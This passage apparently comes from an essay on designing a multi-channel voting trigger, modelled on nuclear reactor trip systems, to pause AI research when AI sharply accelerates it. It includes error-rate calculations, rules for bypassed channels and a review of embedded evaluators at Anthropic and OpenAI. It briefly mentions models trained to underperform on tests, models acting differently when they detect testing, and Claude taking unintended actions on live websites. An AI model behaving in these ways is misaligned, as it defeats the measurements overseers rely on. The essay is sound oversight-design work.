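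One possible set would start with the Epoch index. A second organization could measure pretraining loss on text kept secret from developers. A third could audit company records for the length of tasks that AI completes in real research, and an assessor inside the company could estimate the overall pace from interviews and internal data. Each would convert its result into a multiple of the company's earlier pace. The loss and the work records would provide diversity because neither depends on benchmark questions.

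The company also should not fund the channels directly. A shared fund that every developer pays into would prevent one company from closing a channel by cancelling a contract. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there is not yet a settled system for funding independent evaluation, or a standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

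An outside body would count the votes and publish the result. The company and the assessors would agree on the setpoints and the number of calls before the first reading, so nobody could reinterpret a reading of 1.97 afterwards.

The vote also has to result in a pause. At Salem, the channels and the logic worked, but the breakers failed to open. The equivalent failure for AI would be a valid vote followed by weeks of argument over what to pause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments, data centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause specific AI research workloads. If the company and the data centre operator could each stop the work, the trigger would have two separate breakers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing a worldwide "pause button" that works through control of computing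 power.

Developers have paused or slowed training, but only at times they chose themselves. OpenAI's leaders say it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. A real test of the link would be an unannounced drill in which the outside body orders a halt to a small training run and measures how long it takes. The agreement should also state what ends a pause, because Salem's operators restarted the reactor after the first failure without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

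### A worked example

Suppose each channel gives one reading a quarter. It misses a real crossing of the limit 10 percent of the time, and it calls falsely in 5 percent of the quarters without one. These rates are illustrative, although a channel as precise as METR's estimate could achieve them at true paces of 2 and 1.25. With error rates this high, the approximations used for reactor channels are too rough, so the calculation has to include every combination. A two-out-of-four system misses a crossing if three or four channels miss it, and the chance of this is

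4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037, or 0.37 percent.

The last column of the table adds a 5 percent chance that a single cause makes every channel in service miss the problem. With all four channels in service, the chance of a miss becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0037, or 5.4 percent.

| State | Calls needed | Missed crossing | False alarm | Missed crossing with shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in service | 2 of 4 | 0.37% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
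| One bypassed | 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| One tripped | 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 14% | 5.1% |
| One bypassed, one tripped | 1 of 2 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Two bypassed | 2 of 2 | 19% | 0.25% | 23% |

A bypass makes a miss almost eight times as likely if the channels are independent, but only 1.4 times as likely with the shared cause, because that cause already accounts for 93 percent of all misses. Adding channels could never bring the total chance of a miss below 5 percent, while halving the chance of the shared cause would bring it down to 2.9 percent. A designer with four channels should therefore work on separating them before adding more.

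False alarms matter more here than in a reactor because the channels are much less precise. At 1.4 percent a quarter, a false alarm would occur about once every 18 years. With one channel held at "yes", a false alarm would occur about once every 21 months. Few companies would accept a trigger that might stop their work every other year for no reason, so holding a channel at "yes" can only be a short-term measure.

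The choice of two votes depends on how much worse a missed crossing is than a needless pause. Suppose one quarter in twenty contains a real crossing. With independent channels, two-out-of-four is then better than three-out-of-four if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a needless pause, and better than one-out-of-four if a miss is less than about 900 times as bad. People who disagree widely about the danger of AI could therefore still agree on two votes. Nobody has a common scale for comparing the two errors for AI, whereas the Babcock & Wilcox owners could compare theirs more exactly because both could end in a core melt and they had estimates of how often.

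### What counts as a bypass

An AI channel is bypassed when it has no valid reading and its vote stays at "no". This could happen if a benchmark's makers are replacing it, an assessor has lost access, or a company has suspended a test. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. All channels that relied on those tests would have lost their readings at the same time, until someone built a substitute.

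A reactor channel is out of service for a few hours a quarter, but an AI channel that misses one quarterly reading is out for three months. If each channel missed one reading in ten at random, at least one channel would be out in 34 percent of quarters, and two or more would be out in 5 percent. Bypass would be routine, and the rules for losing a second channel would apply about once every five years.

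The rule for handling a lost channel should depend on who caused the loss. Reactor sensors measure a physical process that can't benefit from their failure, so the choice between bypassing and tripping a channel depends only on the risk of each error. A company that wants to avoid a pause benefits from losing a channel if the lost channel counts as a "no" vote. If withdrawing access put the channel in the tripped state, the company would have a reason to keep access open.

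| What happened | State of the channel | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark's makers replace it | Bypassed, after 30 days' public notice | One missed reading |
| An assessor runs out of staff or money | Bypassed | One missed reading |
| The company suspends a test for safety | Bypassed, with public notice within a week | One missed reading, unless the outside body accepts a substitute test |
| The company withdraws access or data for another reason | Tripped | Until access returns |
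| A second channel is lost for any reason | The second is tripped and the first stays bypassed | One missed reading, then a pause |

The notice periods and limits are suggestions. The assessor or the company could request a bypass, but only the outside body that counts the votes should be able to approve it. A public page should show the state of all four channels, as the display in a reactor control room does. Once a bypass reaches its limit, the channel should be tripped. For a planned replacement, the old and new benchmarks should run side by side for at least two readings so that any difference between them is not mistaken for a change in pace.

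The last row follows the NRC's rule for two failed channels. In the example, the rule keeps the chance of a miss at 1 percent, compared with 19 percent if both channels were bypassed. A company that withdrew access from two channels would supply the two votes needed to start the pause.

The third row is the hardest to apply fairly. Anthropic had a good safety reason to cut internet access, and a rule that immediately tripped the channel would have discouraged it from doing so. But a company could also give a safety reason for suspending a test it expected to fail. The outside body would therefore have to judge the evidence in each case, although the system was supposed to work without judgment.

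### Testing a channel with known cases

A reactor technician tests a bistable by feeding it a signal whose correct result is known. The closest equivalent for an AI channel is to give its assessors altered records of model scores. The tester takes a record of steady progress and halves the time between models after a chosen date, which doubles the pace. The tester then mixes altered and unaltered records, doesn't tell the assessors which are which, and counts the accelerations they miss and the ones they wrongly report.

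This checks the calculation but not the tests that produced the scores. To check those, the tester could give assessors saved copies of a model from different stages of training and see whether the assessors rank the copies correctly and get the gaps between them roughly right. Some copies should be models that a developer has trained to perform below their ability during tests. If the assessors didn't notice the underperformance, the channel would have a fault that could also affect every other channel using behavioural tests.

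To show with 95 percent confidence that a channel misses fewer than 10 percent of crossings, testers need 29 known crossings without a miss. To show with the same confidence that it gives false alarms in less than 5 percent of quiet periods, they need 59 quiet periods without a false alarm. Testers could use artificial records to get this many cases, but there are too few real ones, since the only clear examples of a speed-up so far are the one in 2024 and the recent one at Anthropic.

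Past events are still useful for measuring delay. For example, with a setpoint of 1.63, a channel based on METR's successive estimates for Anthropic would have tripped by the time the estimates reached about 1.7. Replaying the data for each channel would show which respond first and by how many months.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Reactor channels measure physical quantities, and their failure rates come from thousands of records. Four AI channels with quarterly readings would produce only 160 readings in ten years, nearly all of them from quarters without a threshold crossing. The 10 and 5 percent figures in the example could be several times too high or too low, and finding out would take decades of operation.

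Companies and their models can also influence the measurements. A company can tune its models to a benchmark, delay a release or redact a finding, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. These distortions push several channels in the same direction, so the example's 5 percent figure for shared causes may be far too low. The best defence is to pair channels that companies have opposite reasons to distort, such as benchmarks and pretraining loss.

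Another gap is that engineers can base a reactor's setpoint on roughly what pressure the vessel can withstand, while an AI trigger set at a doubled pace of research rests on convention. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Her objection applies most strongly to a trigger meant to measure danger. Pace is easier to define, and justifying a trigger based on it requires only the weaker claim that a sudden acceleration leaves too little time to find out how dangerous the models are.

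Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction and leaves decay heat that operators know how to remove. The state that follows a pause at one AI company is not as well understood. Its rivals may continue, and its safety researchers may lose access to the newest models. These risks make a spurious pause relatively more harmful than a spurious reactor trip, and they strengthen the case for pausing particular kinds of work instead of the whole company.

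AI development has one advantage, which is time. A missed reactor trip may do damage within minutes, whereas a missed threshold crossing leads to harm over months, if at all, and the next quarterly reading may catch it. If errors were independent from one quarter to the next, even a single channel would miss the same crossing twice in a row only 1 percent of the time. But errors in method last longer than a quarter, so repeating the reading helps with misses caused by noise and does little about misses that share a cause.

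### Alternatives to a vote

A composite index, which averages the channels instead of counting votes, makes better use of the data. Four readings just below the setpoint produce no votes, although together they are strong evidence of a speed-up. If the four channels have METR's precision and independent errors, averaging them halves the typical error. If the index's setpoint were then adjusted so that it missed 0.37 percent of crossings, the same as the vote, it would give a false alarm in 0.08 percent of quarters, compared with 1.4 percent for the vote.

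This advantage disappears when one channel is badly wrong. If all four channels have the same setpoint, a two-out-of-four vote is the same as comparing the second-highest reading with the setpoint, so the vote is unaffected by how low the lowest reading is, while an averaged index moves with every reading. If one channel is stuck at 1, meaning no acceleration, when the true pace is 2, the index would miss the crossing 28 percent of the time and the vote 2.8 percent. The index also needs weights, which gives companies something more to bargain over. A sensible compromise is to publish the index as an early warning and use the vote to start the pause.

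The main attraction of halting at a two-month time horizon is that a single strict threshold is the easiest rule to explain and enforce. Nobody can use disagreement between measures as an excuse for delay. But a single channel as precise as METR's would need a setpoint of about 1.3 to match the vote's 0.37 percent miss rate. At that setpoint, it would trigger a pause in 40 percent of quarters when the true pace was 1.25.

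A company can also make progress that the chosen measure does not cover. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish their weights. At a fixed perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity alone could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is far from certain that it would.

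Expert judgment can handle questions that no fixed rule can. METR used it to separate AI's contribution from other causes, and much of the redacted evidence it examined had several plausible interpretations. An expert panel could also recognize a danger that nobody had thought to measure. At Browns Ferry, four float switches worked correctly but could not detect such a danger. But experts can disagree about nearly identical numbers, as METR did in November when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, and outsiders cannot check a judgment based on secret evidence.

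Human judgment serves as a backup in reactors. Operators can trip the reactor by hand even when the channels have not triggered a trip, and at Salem a manual trip prevented serious damage. An expert panel could have the same role in an AI trigger, able to start a pause when the vote has not, but not to cancel one. The panel's false alarms would add to the chance of a needless pause, but the panel would give the system some protection against the shared cause behind most of the vote's misses.

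### How today's embedded assessors compare

Outside assessors could supply some of the channels, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let them work inside their offices. Anthropic gives them more access than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR staff have access similar to an employee's and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Six METR employees use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

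Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Two months later, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold, which suggests that these ties do not prevent criticism. The point about authority still holds, because METR can publish a finding but cannot start a pause.

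Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting company Accenture, would make a weak independent channel however good its tests were, because it has so much at stake in the relationship. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

OpenAI has more assessors with narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares this to contract work. None of these tasks measures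 how fast AI is speeding up research, so OpenAI has no outside channel for tracking that pace.

The terms also limit what the assessors could report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction for a trigger, because METR's evidence for a lasting speed-up at Anthropic depended partly on unreleased models. The complete findings do go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

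Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

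| Requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity and setpoint | METR has estimated pace, and the company's threshold is 2 | No assessor measures pace |
| Separate data, staff, funding and access | METR takes no payment but relies on company data and access | Four organizations, all dependent on OpenAI for access |
| A channel of a different kind | Interviews and internal records alongside AECI | Several methods, all applied to alignment and safeguards |
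| Vote fixed in advance | None announced | None announced |
| Tested link to a pause | None announced | None announced; Transluce's full findings go to a board committee |
| Default when data stop | Assessors can disclose redactions, with no automatic effect | Assessors can disclose redactions or refusals, with no automatic effect |

The right to disclose redactions is the most useful feature both companies share. Like the light that indicates a bypassed channel, a disclosure shows the public that part of a reading is missing, even if they cannot see which part. Under the bypass rules above, that disclosure could also change the channel's vote.

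Regular readings would take more staff, but not very many. Four teams at each of four companies would come to about 40 people if each team needed the 2.5 full-time people that METR's assessment of Anthropic took. METR has already tried a common procedure at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though the report covered the risk of misaligned AI agents, not the pace of research. If METR supplied all the teams, a mistake in its method would affect every channel at every company, so at least three of the four channels would have to come from someone else.
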